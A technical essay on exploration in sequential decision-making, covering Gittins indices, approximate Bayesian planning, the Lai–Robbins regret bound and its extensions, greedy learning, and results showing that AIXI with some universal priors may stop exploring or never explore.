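For slot machines, *Gittens Index* [sic] (2019), a short online explainer, reprints some of Gittins's own figures for a discount factor of 0.75. An arm with a uniform prior and no pulls has an index of 0.621, so this agent, too, would try it before an arm known to pay 0.6. (The table counts the uniform prior as one win and one loss.) The agent's expected payoff from the arm is 0.5 at the start, after one win and one loss, and after two wins and two losses, but the index falls from 0.621 to 0.576 to 0.555.

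The agent chooses the untried arm over the two familiar ones, although it expects the same reward from all three. Early results from the untried arm would change its estimate most, and it can keep the arm if they are good and drop it if they are bad. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017) calls the excess of the index over the expected reward the learning component. It is 0.121 for the untried arm and 0.055 for the most familiar one. The choice would look like a taste for novelty to an observer, but the agent does not receive this excess as a reward. If it cared only about the next pull, all three indices would be 0.5.

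Two results for arms with normally distributed rewards support this reading. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that an arm's index never falls when the agent becomes more uncertain about the arm but its expected reward stays the same. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, for very patient agents, the index approaches a plausible upper limit on the arm's average reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent believes there is roughly a 1 per cent chance that the true average exceeds this limit. A patient optimal agent therefore acts almost as if each arm's average reward were at the top of its plausible range, and the bonuses that designers give to simpler learners imitate this behaviour.

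Gittins's theorem has strict conditions. The arms must be independent, so that pulling one gives no information about another, and an arm must not change while the agent leaves it alone. A prospector with two neighbouring sites breaks the first condition, since a dry hole at one makes success at the other less likely. In bandit problems with no natural end, the discount factor must also be the same at every step. A deadline alone can make the index rule suboptimal. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a counterexample in which the index rule moves to the second arm at a threshold of about 0.082, while the optimal plan waits until 0.116. With two arms and few pulls, however, the same study found the two policies almost indistinguishable in practice. Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile", but they give several problems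 outside its conditions in which the index still does very well.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

Most environments aren't bandits with independent arms, so the agent has to solve the full equation. This is hard because there are so many beliefs it might come to hold. Two unknown arms and up to 100 pulls give about 4.6 million combinations of wins and losses, which a computer can handle, but five arms give about 47 trillion. In a Markov decision process with ten states and four actions, the agent has to learn 40 separate distributions over next states. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, wrote that the equation solves the control problem in theory, but "in practice, the problem only begins with these equations".

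The approximation that takes the least computation is to hold the belief fixed while planning, then update it after acting and plan again. *EUBRL* (2025) describes this shortcut, the "mean MDP", as simple but effective. But it removes the term that accounts for the value of information. In the two-arm example, such an agent always takes the arm that gives 0.6, so a designer who uses the shortcut has to add some other reason to explore. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, proposed keeping some of the value of information by treating the current choice as a bandit problem, for which Gittins indices are fairly easy to compute.

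Tree search still accounts for how the agent's beliefs will change, but it doesn't examine every possible plan. The program draws one possible environment from its beliefs, simulates a sequence of actions there, and records the reward. It repeats this thousands of times, mostly trying sequences that have gone well. Because later actions in each simulated history may depend on earlier observations, the search can find that a test leads to more reward overall. It can also miss a test whose benefit comes after the simulations end. *VariBASed* (2026) combines a similar search with a neural network that approximates the agent's beliefs. Training the network takes a lot of computation, but afterwards it produces a belief quickly whenever the planner needs one. Researchers call this trade amortisation.

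Sometimes the problem itself allows a smaller state. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) covers a way of training language models in which the model attempts each question several times and learns by comparing the attempts. The trainer must divide a limited number of attempts among the questions without knowing how likely the model is to solve each one. The method gives every question the same uniform prior as the untried arm above, and its state is just the updated counts of successes and failures.

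Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, avoids planning over beliefs. As *Knowledge is reward* (2021) describes it, the agent draws one environment at random from its beliefs and acts as would be best if that environment were the real one. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) still uses the method, applying it to beliefs about how good each action is in each state. An unsure agent explores because it draws different environments on different occasions, but it doesn't weigh the value of exploring. In the two-arm example, it draws a success rate above 0.6 with probability 0.4, so it starts with the unknown arm 40 per cent of the time, whether it has four pulls left or one. On a last pull, this lowers the expected reward by 0.04.

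Posterior sampling also never chooses an action whose only use is to inform. If the prospector knew what was under the ground, he would either drill or walk away, and would never pay $10,000 for a sounding. Posterior sampling chooses only actions that would be best if he knew, so it would never buy the sounding, although buying it is the best plan.

A fourth approach replaces explicit planning with training. The designer trains a neural network with a memory on a large number of tasks, adjusting it to earn as much as possible over its whole time in each. The network isn't told which task it faces, so to score well on average it has to spend some early steps finding out. The distribution of training tasks serves as the prior, and a network that did as well as possible on them would be Bayes-optimal for that prior. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of this work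 up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, gives the example of a driver on an unfamiliar race track. The driver does best to drive and brake a few times to learn how slippery the surface is, even though this makes the first lap slower.

Some of these networks carry their beliefs implicitly in memory, while others represent them explicitly. Neither kind needs an exploration bonus in its final objective, but finding good behaviour during training is itself an exploration problem, so *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a bonus during training. An agent that can explore without a drive to explore may therefore still need one while it is being trained.

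### Where the exploring goes, and when it stops

Tse's simulations show how an agent explores when exploration is a means to its goal. Two controllers each steered a noisy system with three variables and six unknown parameters. One treated its current parameter estimates as exact, while the other used an approximation to dual control that took future learning into account. In the first task only one variable had to reach a target at the end, and in the second all three did. The table gives each controller's average penalty over 20 runs, which is the squared miss at the end plus a small term for control effort.

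| Task | Parameters known | Estimates treated as exact | Dual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable on target | 6 | 114 | 14 |
| All three on target | 15 | 104 | 28 |

The dual controller pushed the system harder at the beginning, when learning was most useful, and much harder in the second, harder task, where a good result required better knowledge of the parameters. It didn't aim to learn as much as possible in either task. The other controller learned only by accident, and did slightly better on the second task because the extra effort it required happened to reveal more. This pattern is what we would expect from the Bellman equation, but the results come from 20 runs on a single system with one set of true parameters, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other systems.

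Tse also identified a class of problems in which the optimal controller never probes. When the system is linear with known parameters, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, the controller's actions don't affect how accurate its later estimates will be. The controller is uncertain throughout and learns as measurements come in, but it doesn't explore because no action would help it learn faster.

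The value of exploring also depends on how many pulls remain, as the step from three pulls to four showed. Exploration tends to come early because a discovery can improve only the pulls that come after it.

Exploration also comes to an end. The learning component of the Gittins index shrinks quickly toward zero as observations accumulate. An agent may stop exploring well before it is certain, once nothing it could still learn would improve its later choices enough to make up for the reward it gives up by exploring. In the four-pull example, it goes back to the known arm after a single failure. Further pulls of that arm teach it nothing about the other one, and fewer and fewer pulls remain in which a discovery could be useful. It therefore never returns to the other arm, although it still estimates a 16 per cent chance that the other arm is better.

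## Why a learner that succeeds everywhere must explore

The agent with four pulls left gave up on the unknown arm after one failure, which was a sensible risk given its prior. A designer who wants a learner to do well wherever someone uses it may have no prior to justify such risks. Statisticians have worked out how much this kind of learner has to explore without using a prior in their argument.

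### Regret and the uniformly good learner

The argument measures a learner by its regret, a notion that the statistician Herbert Robbins introduced in 1952. Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with always acting as someone would who knew the environment. In a bandit problem, that person would pull the best arm every time. If the best arm pays μ\* on average, the regret after *T* rounds is

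R(*T*) = *T*μ\* − (expected total reward) = Σₐ (μ\* − μₐ) × (expected pulls of arm *a*).

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.5. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.1 reward on average, so the expected regret is 0.1 times the expected number of those pulls.

A greedy learner always pulls the arm with the best record so far. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) recall the standard example of how this fails in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. The learner tries each arm once, and the better arm happens to fail while the worse one succeeds. The worse arm's average then stays above zero while the better arm's stays at zero, so the learner never tries the better arm again. With the two arms above, this happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Over a million rounds, this failure alone reduces expected total reward by about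 20,000.

A learner that explores at a constant rate also loses a fixed amount of reward per round. If it picks an arm at random 1 per cent of the time, it loses at least 500 over a million rounds and another 500 over the next million.

A uniformly good learner avoids both faults. Its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of *T* in every environment of some class. Regret proportional to log *T* is allowed, but regret proportional to *T* or its square root is not. The definition must cover every environment in the class because no useful lower limit on regret could apply to every learner in a single environment. A learner that always pulls the first arm, for example, has no regret where that arm is best.

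### The Lai–Robbins bound

In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved that a uniformly good learner has to pull every inferior arm again and again. As *T* grows, it must pull inferior arm *a* at least about

log *T* ÷ KL(*a*, best)

times on average. The divergence measures how quickly pulls of arm *a* show that it does not pay as well as the best arm. For arms that pay or fail with probabilities *x* and *y*, it is *x* log(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)). With *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.6, this gives 0.0204 in natural logarithms, or about 0.029 bits.

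The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the formula gives 13.8 ÷ 0.0204, or about 677 pulls of the worse arm in a million rounds. Each pull loses 0.1 in reward, for a total loss of about 68. The table compares other worse arms with a best arm that pays 0.6.

| Inferior arm pays | KL divergence | Pulls in a million rounds | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.184 | 75 | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.0204 | 677 | 68 |
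| 0.59 | 0.00021 | 66,500 | 665 |

The learner loses less reward each time it pulls an arm that is nearly as good as the best one, but it has to pull that arm so often that it loses more in total.

The learner can never permanently stop exploring. The formula gives 338 pulls of the 0.5 arm in a thousand rounds, 677 in a million and 1,015 in a billion. Exploration becomes steadily rarer, but each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds another 113 pulls.

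### Two worlds that look alike

In *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, Kaufmann and Garivier (2017) give a short alternative to Lai and Robbins's long proof. They consider the same learner in two worlds. In world A, the two arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. World B is the same except that the second arm's mean reward is slightly above 0.6, making it the better arm.

1. Consider the runs in which the learner pulls the second arm in fewer than half of the *T* rounds. In world A, almost every run must be like this, because any other run loses at least 0.1 × *T*/2.
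2. In world B, almost no run can be like this. Each such run loses an amount proportional to *T*, while the average loss must grow more slowly than any power of *T*. The probability of such a run can therefore be little more than 1/*T*.
3. The learner doesn't know which world it is in, so only its observations can make it behave so differently. The first arm pays the same in both worlds, which means that all the evidence comes from the second. In world A, each pull of that arm adds about 0.0204 on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of A.
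4. No yes-or-no fact about a run can distinguish the worlds better than the whole run does. An event that is nearly certain in A and has a probability of about 1/*T* in B therefore requires total evidence of at least about log *T*. Dividing by the evidence per pull gives the bound.

A learner that wrongly dismissed the second arm in world B could lose reward for a million rounds, so to succeed there it can make this mistake in only about one in a million runs. It therefore needs odds of about a million to one against world B before it dismisses the arm, and in world A it reaches those odds after 677 pulls.

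### Learners that reach the bound

Some learners explore no more than the bound requires, to leading order. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace most of them to an idea in the 1985 paper. For each arm, the learner computes an upper confidence bound, the highest average reward still plausible given the arm's record. In the simplest version, it then pulls the arm with the highest bound.

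One version counts an average as plausible while the number of pulls times that average's divergence from the arm's record is below roughly log *t*, where *t* is the time. The divergence of 0.6 from a record of 0.5 is about 0.0204, so an arm with that record could still plausibly pay 0.6 until it has had about log *t* ÷ 0.0204 pulls, which is the number in the Lai–Robbins bound. As log *t* rises, the learner tries the arm again.

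Lai published a rule of this kind in 1987. Ren and Zhang note that it reaches the bound and comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy over long horizons, under mild conditions on the prior. An agent that plans with a prior and a learner that must succeed everywhere may therefore explore in much the same way. Posterior sampling also reaches the bound for many common kinds of reward.

The theorem is only about how many pulls a learner makes, not why it makes them. The learner might make the 677 pulls because it has calculated what the information is worth, because it gets a bonus for trying arms it has seldom tried, or because it has a taste for novelty.

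### How much a million rounds really require

The figure of 677 comes from applying a growth rate to a particular horizon, so it is not a strict minimum. If the arms pay 0.599 and 0.600, the same formula gives 6.6 million pulls of the worse arm in a million rounds, which is impossible. Kaufmann and Garivier recommend a different kind of bound for arms this close. For *K* arms that pay or fail, every learner has some environment in which its regret after *T* rounds is at least √(*KT*)/20. With two arms and a million rounds, that is about 71. This worst-case bound holds at every horizon and for every learner, uniformly good or not, but the hardest environment may change with *T*.

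Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, measures how far the logarithmic bound can be from practice. The paper shows that the proofs of 33 classical results, most of them limits of this kind, follow a common scheme. Each proof starts from an exact statement. For the bandit bounds, this is that the total evidence equals the number of pulls of each arm times the evidence per pull, summed over the arms. The later steps are mostly inequalities, and the paper gives the size of the loss at nearly every step.

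One test used the ten most-rated films in a public set of ratings as arms, with a reward whenever a viewer gave the film at least four stars. After 20,000 rounds, learners that reach the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run had only 53 to 81 per cent of the regret given by its logarithmic formula. The theorem concerns the limit as *T* grows, so this result doesn't contradict it, but at that point the formula overstates how much a good learner needs to explore.

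Step 2 of the proof helps to explain why. Being uniformly good doesn't limit a learner's mistakes at any particular horizon. If a learner wrongly neglected the second arm in world B once in a thousand runs, instead of once in a million, the same argument would require only about 338 pulls in world A. The bound Balsubramani could prove from the learners' actual behaviour was weaker still, accounting for only 16 to 37 per cent of their pulls of the inferior films. The logarithmic bound is therefore good evidence that a learner has to keep exploring, but it is a poor guide to how much exploration is needed by a particular horizon.

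### Environments with many states

In a Markov decision process, the alternative worlds can differ in where actions lead as well as in what rewards they bring. Apostolos Burnetas and Michael Katehakis extended the bound to such environments in 1997. They assumed that the environment is ergodic, which means the learner keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. The learner then has to try each inferior action about (log *T*)/*D* times, where *D* is the divergence between that action and the most similar one that would be worth choosing. It never has to seek out a state to try an action there, because it will pass through every state anyway.

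In most environments an agent can avoid places with low rewards. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, assume only that the agent can get from any state to any other. Their example has two loops of five states each. The inner loop gives an average reward of 2 per step and the outer loop gives 1, with random noise in both. A good learner soon finds that the inner loop is better, but while it stays there it can't rule out a world where the outer loop's average is 2.1. To do well in that world too, it has to keep going back to the outer loop. Boone and Maillard call uniformly good learners consistent, and write that such learners "must fetch information".

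The rewards in this example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The hardest world to rule out is one where every step of the outer loop pays just over 1 more than it really does. Each step on that loop adds 0.5 to the evidence, so a learner that takes a million steps in total would need to take about 28 of them there, or between five and six laps.

Boone and Maillard add two requirements that matter little in an ordinary bandit problem:

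- **Co-exploration.** If several regions of the environment are equally good, the learner has to visit all of them, and more than logarithmically often. Suppose both loops paid 2. An arbitrarily small rise in the pay of one would make it the only best loop, and the smaller the rise, the more visits the learner needs to rule it out. Time in either loop costs nothing, since both are optimal, but travelling between them may.
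- **Navigation.** Because the agent has to travel to a distant state and back, the cheapest way to gather the evidence depends on the layout of the environment.

The minimum regret then comes from solving an optimisation problem, which is to find the feasible pattern of visits that rules out every confusing world with the least regret. This problem is computationally hard in general. Even checking whether a proposed pattern gathers enough evidence is coNP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it. Boone and Maillard do not give a learner that reaches their bound.

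Both results assume that the agent can always get from one state to another, which rules out traps because the agent can recover from any mistake. Suppose instead that an agent has to choose between two unmarked doors, one of which leads to a room without rewards and locks behind the agent. No learner can keep its regret low for both arrangements of the rooms. The bound then has no uniformly good learner to apply to, so the argument gives no reason to explore.

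### When one arm tells about another

So far each arm has given information only about itself. In 1997, Todd Graves and Lai developed a general theory that also covers arms whose rewards are related. *Lipschitz Bandits* (Magureanu, Combes and Proutiere, 2014) applies it to arms arranged along a line, where the average rewards of neighbouring arms differ by at most a known amount.

For each inferior arm, they look for the world that is hardest to tell from the real one among those in which that arm is as good as the best. Raising one arm's reward may force its neighbours up too, so pulls of the neighbours also help to rule that world out. If the learner pulls arm *i* about *cᵢ* log *T* times, the bound comes from choosing the numbers *cᵢ* to

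minimise Σᵢ *cᵢ*(μ\* − μᵢ), subject to Σᵢ *cᵢ* KL(real arm *i*, arm *i* in the confusing world) ≥ 1 for every inferior arm's confusing world.

Suppose a drug has three possible doses. One cures 60 per cent of patients, and the other two each cure 50 per cent. The doctor knows that the two less effective doses are so similar that their cure rates can't differ by more than 2 percentage points. If one of them cured 60 per cent, the other would have to cure at least 58 per cent, so results from either dose are evidence about both. Over a million patients, the formula gives about 414 uses of each less effective dose, compared with 677 if the doses were unrelated. Using them loses about 83 cures in total instead of 135.

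Sometimes the structure of a problem makes deliberate exploration unnecessary. Suppose a greedy learner knows that the payout rates of two arms add up to 1.1. If it keeps pulling the worse arm, it will eventually learn that this arm pays 0.5, infer that the other pays 0.6, and switch.

Slivkins and colleagues work out exactly when this happens, for any finite set of possible worlds. Greedy learning succeeds when knowing an inferior arm's average reward is always enough to show that the arm is inferior. Otherwise there is a "decoy", a possible world in which some inferior arm has the same average reward as in the real world but is the best arm. A greedy learner that starts with one sample of each arm then has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of coming to believe in the decoy and pulling that arm forever. The rewards it sees won't correct the mistake, because the decoy predicts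 them correctly.

This is the Lai–Robbins argument with the roles reversed, since the real world is a confusing alternative to the decoy. Without a decoy, any learner succeeds as long as it stops pulling arms it knows to be inferior. But decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails in almost all problems of several standard types, including those where neighbouring arms have similar rewards.

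### Exploring without meaning to

Greedy learning does better when circumstances vary from one choice to the next. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies a decision-maker who sees some facts about each new case before choosing, as a doctor does with each patient. Doctors have a strong reason to want a greedy rule, because it may be unethical to give a patient anything but the treatment that currently looks best.

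In a simple version of the setting, each patient has a trait *x* that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and treatment *i* has an average benefit of βᵢ*x*. The doctor doesn't know β₁ or β₂. The treatment with the larger estimated β currently looks better for patients with *x* = 1, and the other looks better for patients with *x* = −1. Each treatment therefore goes to about half the patients, and both estimates keep improving even if the doctor never experiments.

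Bastani and colleagues call the general condition covariate diversity. It requires that, no matter how the current estimates divide the patients between treatments, the patients in each group vary enough to reveal all the effects of the treatment they get. For two treatments whose benefits depend linearly on the patients' traits, they prove that under this condition a greedy learner's regret grows only as log *T*, the slowest rate any learner can achieve in this setting. The greedy doctor still makes mistakes and learns from them, but she never chooses a treatment in order to learn.

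The guarantee fails if one treatment can end up looking worse for every patient. With more than two treatments, or without enough diversity, the greedy learner succeeds only with some probability, and its average regret can grow in proportion to *T*. Because a decision-maker may not know in advance whether the condition holds, Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, a learner that begins greedily, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and starts to explore only if they are not.

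The practical evidence is mixed. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Alberto Bietti and others on 524 datasets, in which the greedy learner had lower regret than a wide range of other methods on more than 400. Slivkins and colleagues, citing a later version of the same work, note that exploration was needed in some settings. They also prove that, even with varied cases, greedy learning fails in almost every problem if the learner knows only that similar cases and actions bring similar rewards, and has no formula, such as the linear one, to connect them.

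## The view that maximising expected reward explores too little

A uniformly good learner never stops testing the arms that look worse, but a Bayes-optimal agent tests them only while it expects this to increase its total reward. If it discounts future reward, it can stop exploring permanently while it is still wrong about which action is best. Orseau, Leike and Hutter found that this can happen even to AIXI, which has unlimited computing power.

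### What AIXI is

Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. It is the Bayes-optimal agent for a prior over every computable environment, meaning any environment a computer program could simulate, including those that change over time or contain other agents. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it discounts future rewards.

AIXI's prior favours simple environments. If the shortest program that simulates an environment is *K* bits long, the environment gets a weight of 2^(−*K*), so an environment whose program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised this prior in the 1960s to predict sequences of symbols. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment.

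The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Theorists describe the language as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. Different machines give environments different weights, so there are many universal priors. Leike and Hutter use the term broadly, for any prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight.

### The case for AIXI

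*From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, explains why AIXI should need no separate rule for exploring. Like any Bayes-optimal agent, AIXI already includes the value of what it might learn when it calculates an action's expected reward, so it ignores novelty that wouldn't help it earn more reward and stops exploring once it is certain enough.

According to the same report, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent gets a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. In any single environment, another agent may do better. Orseau and Hutter, who co-wrote the report, had proved much of the case against AIXI years earlier. Their theorems are consistent with the report because they concern what happens to AIXI in particular environments, while its exploration is exactly right according to its own prior.

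### Giving up on the better arm

The problem is older than AIXI. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild considered a seller who can charge one of a few prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. The seller discounts the future, updates by Bayes' rule and always follows the optimal policy. Rothschild showed that the seller may settle on one price forever and never learn that another would have earned more.

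An example with two arms shows why. One arm gives a reward with a known probability of 0.6. The other gives a reward with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, which the agent thinks equally likely. Each success on the uncertain arm multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each failure divides them by four.

With a discount factor of 0.9, pulling the known arm forever is worth 6. Trying the uncertain arm, and switching to the known arm as soon as failures outnumber successes, is worth 6.49, so the agent tries it. If the first pull fails, the agent's probability that the arm is good drops to 0.2. Another pull would be worth at most 5.86, so the agent switches to the known arm and never tries the uncertain one again.

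If the uncertain arm succeeds with probability 0.8, there is a 1 in 4 chance that failures will outnumber successes at some point. An agent that has reasoned perfectly therefore ends up on the worse arm forever in a quarter of such cases. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, waits until failures outnumber successes by three, which lowers the chance of giving up on the good arm to 1 in 64. The chance stays above zero at any fixed discount factor below 1.

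Mistakes of this kind are mostly underestimates, because an agent that overestimates an arm keeps pulling it and discovers the error, while an agent that underestimates it avoids it and never does. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in 2001. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that it also affects Bayesian learners, most of whom underestimate an alternative's value.

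### Orseau's proof

As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the truth, but this guarantee doesn't cover actions it never takes. Likewise, the agent in the example is right about the arm it keeps pulling but may be wrong forever about the other.

A stricter test is asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value any policy could still achieve goes to zero over time. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would pass a weak version of this test, in which only the gap's average over time has to go to zero. Orseau's 2010 paper, *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*, refuted the conjecture for any prior that stays fixed from the start. The proof in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, is roughly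 as follows.

1. Imagine a world in which the agent can stay at home for a reward of 1/2 per step, or set out on a trip that pays nothing. The trip lasts so long that almost all the reward the agent still cares about has gone by the time it returns. (With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 steps use up 99 per cent of it.) Later trips are longer, so that a trip begun at step *t* is worth at most 1/*t*.
2. Suppose the agent kept making such trips forever. Since it learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, the value it expects when it sets out would have to sink towards zero.
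3. That cannot happen. The world is deterministic, so nothing the agent sees there counts against it, and its weight in the agent's beliefs never falls below its prior weight. If that weight is 0.001, staying at home always has an expected value of at least 0.0005, because it is worth 1/2 in this world. The agent won't choose a trip that it values at less.
4. The trips therefore stop at some point. Now imagine a second world, identical to the first until then, in which leaving home afterwards brings a reward of 1 at every step. The agent has seen exactly the same things in both worlds, so it stays at home in the second one too. From then on, its shortfall is 1/2 forever.

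Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". AIXI gives the second world some weight from the beginning, because a program could simulate it. By the time the trips stop, however, AIXI assigns such a change too low a probability to justify another trip. No choice of universal prior can prevent this, because the proof holds for all of them.

### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's agent explores for a while before it stops. Leike and Hutter showed that a universal prior can keep AIXI from exploring at all.

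For any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left-hand button, we can construct a punishing world. As long as the agent follows the policy, this world produces observations and rewards exactly as AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments would. As soon as the agent does anything else, the reward drops to zero and stays there forever.

The dogmatic prior combines this world with the ordinary mixture, giving the mixture only a small fraction ε as much weight. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the result is still a universal prior. The table shows what the agent expects if ε is 0.01. In it, *v* is the value of following the policy under the ordinary mixture, on a scale from 0 to 1.

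| | Weight | Value of following the policy | Value of departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing world | 0.9901 | *v* | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.0099 | *v* | at most 1 |
| Both together | 1 | *v* | at most 0.0099 |

Whenever *v* is above 0.01, following the policy is the only optimal action. The agent would expect at most 0.0099 from departing from the policy, even if doing so would bring the maximum reward forever in every ordinary environment.

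Experience doesn't correct this belief. The hypotheses in the table's two rows predict the same observations as long as the agent follows the policy, so their weights stay at 0.9901 and 0.0099 however long it does so. The agent could tell them apart only by departing from the policy, which it thinks would almost certainly ruin it. It will depart only if the policy's prospects become so poor that it has almost nothing to lose.

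In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with an expected reward above zero. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each bit guessed correctly, the prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then averages 1/3, while an agent that tosses a coin averages 1/2.

For an agent with a limited lifetime, this construction can make any policy, however foolish, the only optimal one under some universal prior. Such an agent can have only finitely many histories, so *v* has a lowest possible value across them, and that value is above zero. If ε is below it, the agent never departs from the policy. So if we know only that an agent with a limited lifetime is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, we can't predict anything about its behaviour, including whether it will explore.

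### Other ways to praise AIXI

A second construction, the indifference prior, makes AIXI indifferent between its actions. Suppose the agent has two buttons and will live for *m* steps. On the machine that Leike and Hutter define, every program begins with *m* extra bits, one for each step. A 1 swaps the two buttons at that step, and a 0 leaves them alone. All strings of extra bits are equally likely, so whichever button the agent chooses, it has an even chance of pressing either one, and it can't predict a swap from earlier ones. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and exploring has no value. The construction fails if the agent lives longer than the *m* steps the machine was designed for.

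Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. Any two different policies act differently after some history. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the first policy's action and 0 forever to an agent that takes any other. The second policy does worse than the first in that environment, so it can't be at least as good in all of them. This works for any pair of policies, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

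Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But if AIXI has a dogmatic prior and the measure uses a different one, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The measure's prior can also be chosen so that an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

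### Why prediction is safer

Solomonoff's prior causes no such trouble when the task is only to predict. Consider a predictor that guesses the next bit of a sequence, and suppose for simplicity that each of its hypotheses specifies the whole sequence exactly. It always guesses the bit predicted by the hypotheses with more total weight. Whenever it is wrong, the hypotheses that predicted the wrong bit had at least half of the remaining weight, and it can discard them all. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million, the predictor can make at most 20 mistakes. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence.

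For a predictor, a bad prior adds only a fixed number of mistakes to this limit. With ε at 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs about seven extra bits to run a program for the ordinary machine. Those bits add at most about seven mistakes over the predictor's lifetime, but they can prevent AIXI from ever exploring.

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it eventually sees evidence against each wrong hypothesis that matters, but an agent's actions determine which hypotheses it gets to test. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of interacting agents that uses a result about Bayesian prediction. If the prior includes the true world, predictions converge to the truth even when that world keeps changing. This result doesn't help AIXI to explore, because the predictions converge only for the observations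 that the agent's behaviour produces.

The objection that nobody would give an agent a dogmatic prior is hard to make precise. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind their bad priors unnatural, but it is difficult to say which machines are natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine leaves open how to choose that machine. *From AGI to ASI* accepts that the choice may matter in practice, and suggests training an approximate version of AIXI's predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

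The dogmatic prior is therefore good evidence that Bayes-optimal agents don't always explore, but weak evidence about how much an agent with a sensible prior would explore. Orseau's theorem doesn't require an unusual prior, but it does require a world that changes after the agent has stopped exploring.

### Where Bayesian agents do learn

Leike and Hutter attribute the lack of exploration to discounting, which makes an agent start exploiting before it has learned much. Cases where Bayesian agents succeed support this explanation. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal if its environment is an ergodic Markov decision process with finitely many states and its horizon grows without limit as it gets older. In an ergodic environment, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does.

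A horizon grows in this way if, for example, the agent weights the reward at step *t* by 1/*t*². At step 1,000, about half of the remaining value lies in the next 1,000 steps, while at step 1,000,000 about half lies in the next million. If a thorough survey of the environment takes 10,000 steps, it would use up about 91 per cent of the remaining value when started at step 1,000, but only about 1 per cent when started at step 1,000,000.

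The proof compares the Bayes-optimal agent with an imaginary agent that forgets everything at step *t*, explores the whole environment again and then acts on what it found. If *t* is large, the imaginary agent does almost as well as possible in every environment of the class. The Bayes-optimal agent must do at least as well on average, weighting environments by its own beliefs, so its average shortfall also goes to zero as *t* grows. The true environment always keeps some weight in that average. If the weight stays above 0.01, the shortfall in the true environment is at most 100 times the average, so it also goes to zero.

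Both conditions matter. Some computable environments have traps, and a survey might lead into one, so the newcomer can't offer a safe plan. If the discount factor is fixed, a dogmatic prior can stop the agent from exploring even where it could recover from every mistake. The punishment it expects only has to last longer than its horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, a hundred steps without reward remove all but 0.003 per cent of the value. Rothschild's seller, for example, could have changed his price on any day, but with a fixed discount factor he might never find it worthwhile.

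### Goals other than reward

AIXI's only goal is reward, while the claim about instrumental curiosity covers nearly any goal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI pursue other goals by assigning a utility to its whole history of actions and observations. They require the utility to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision, and they prove that an optimal policy exists for every such utility. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button at step *t*. It should press the button eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

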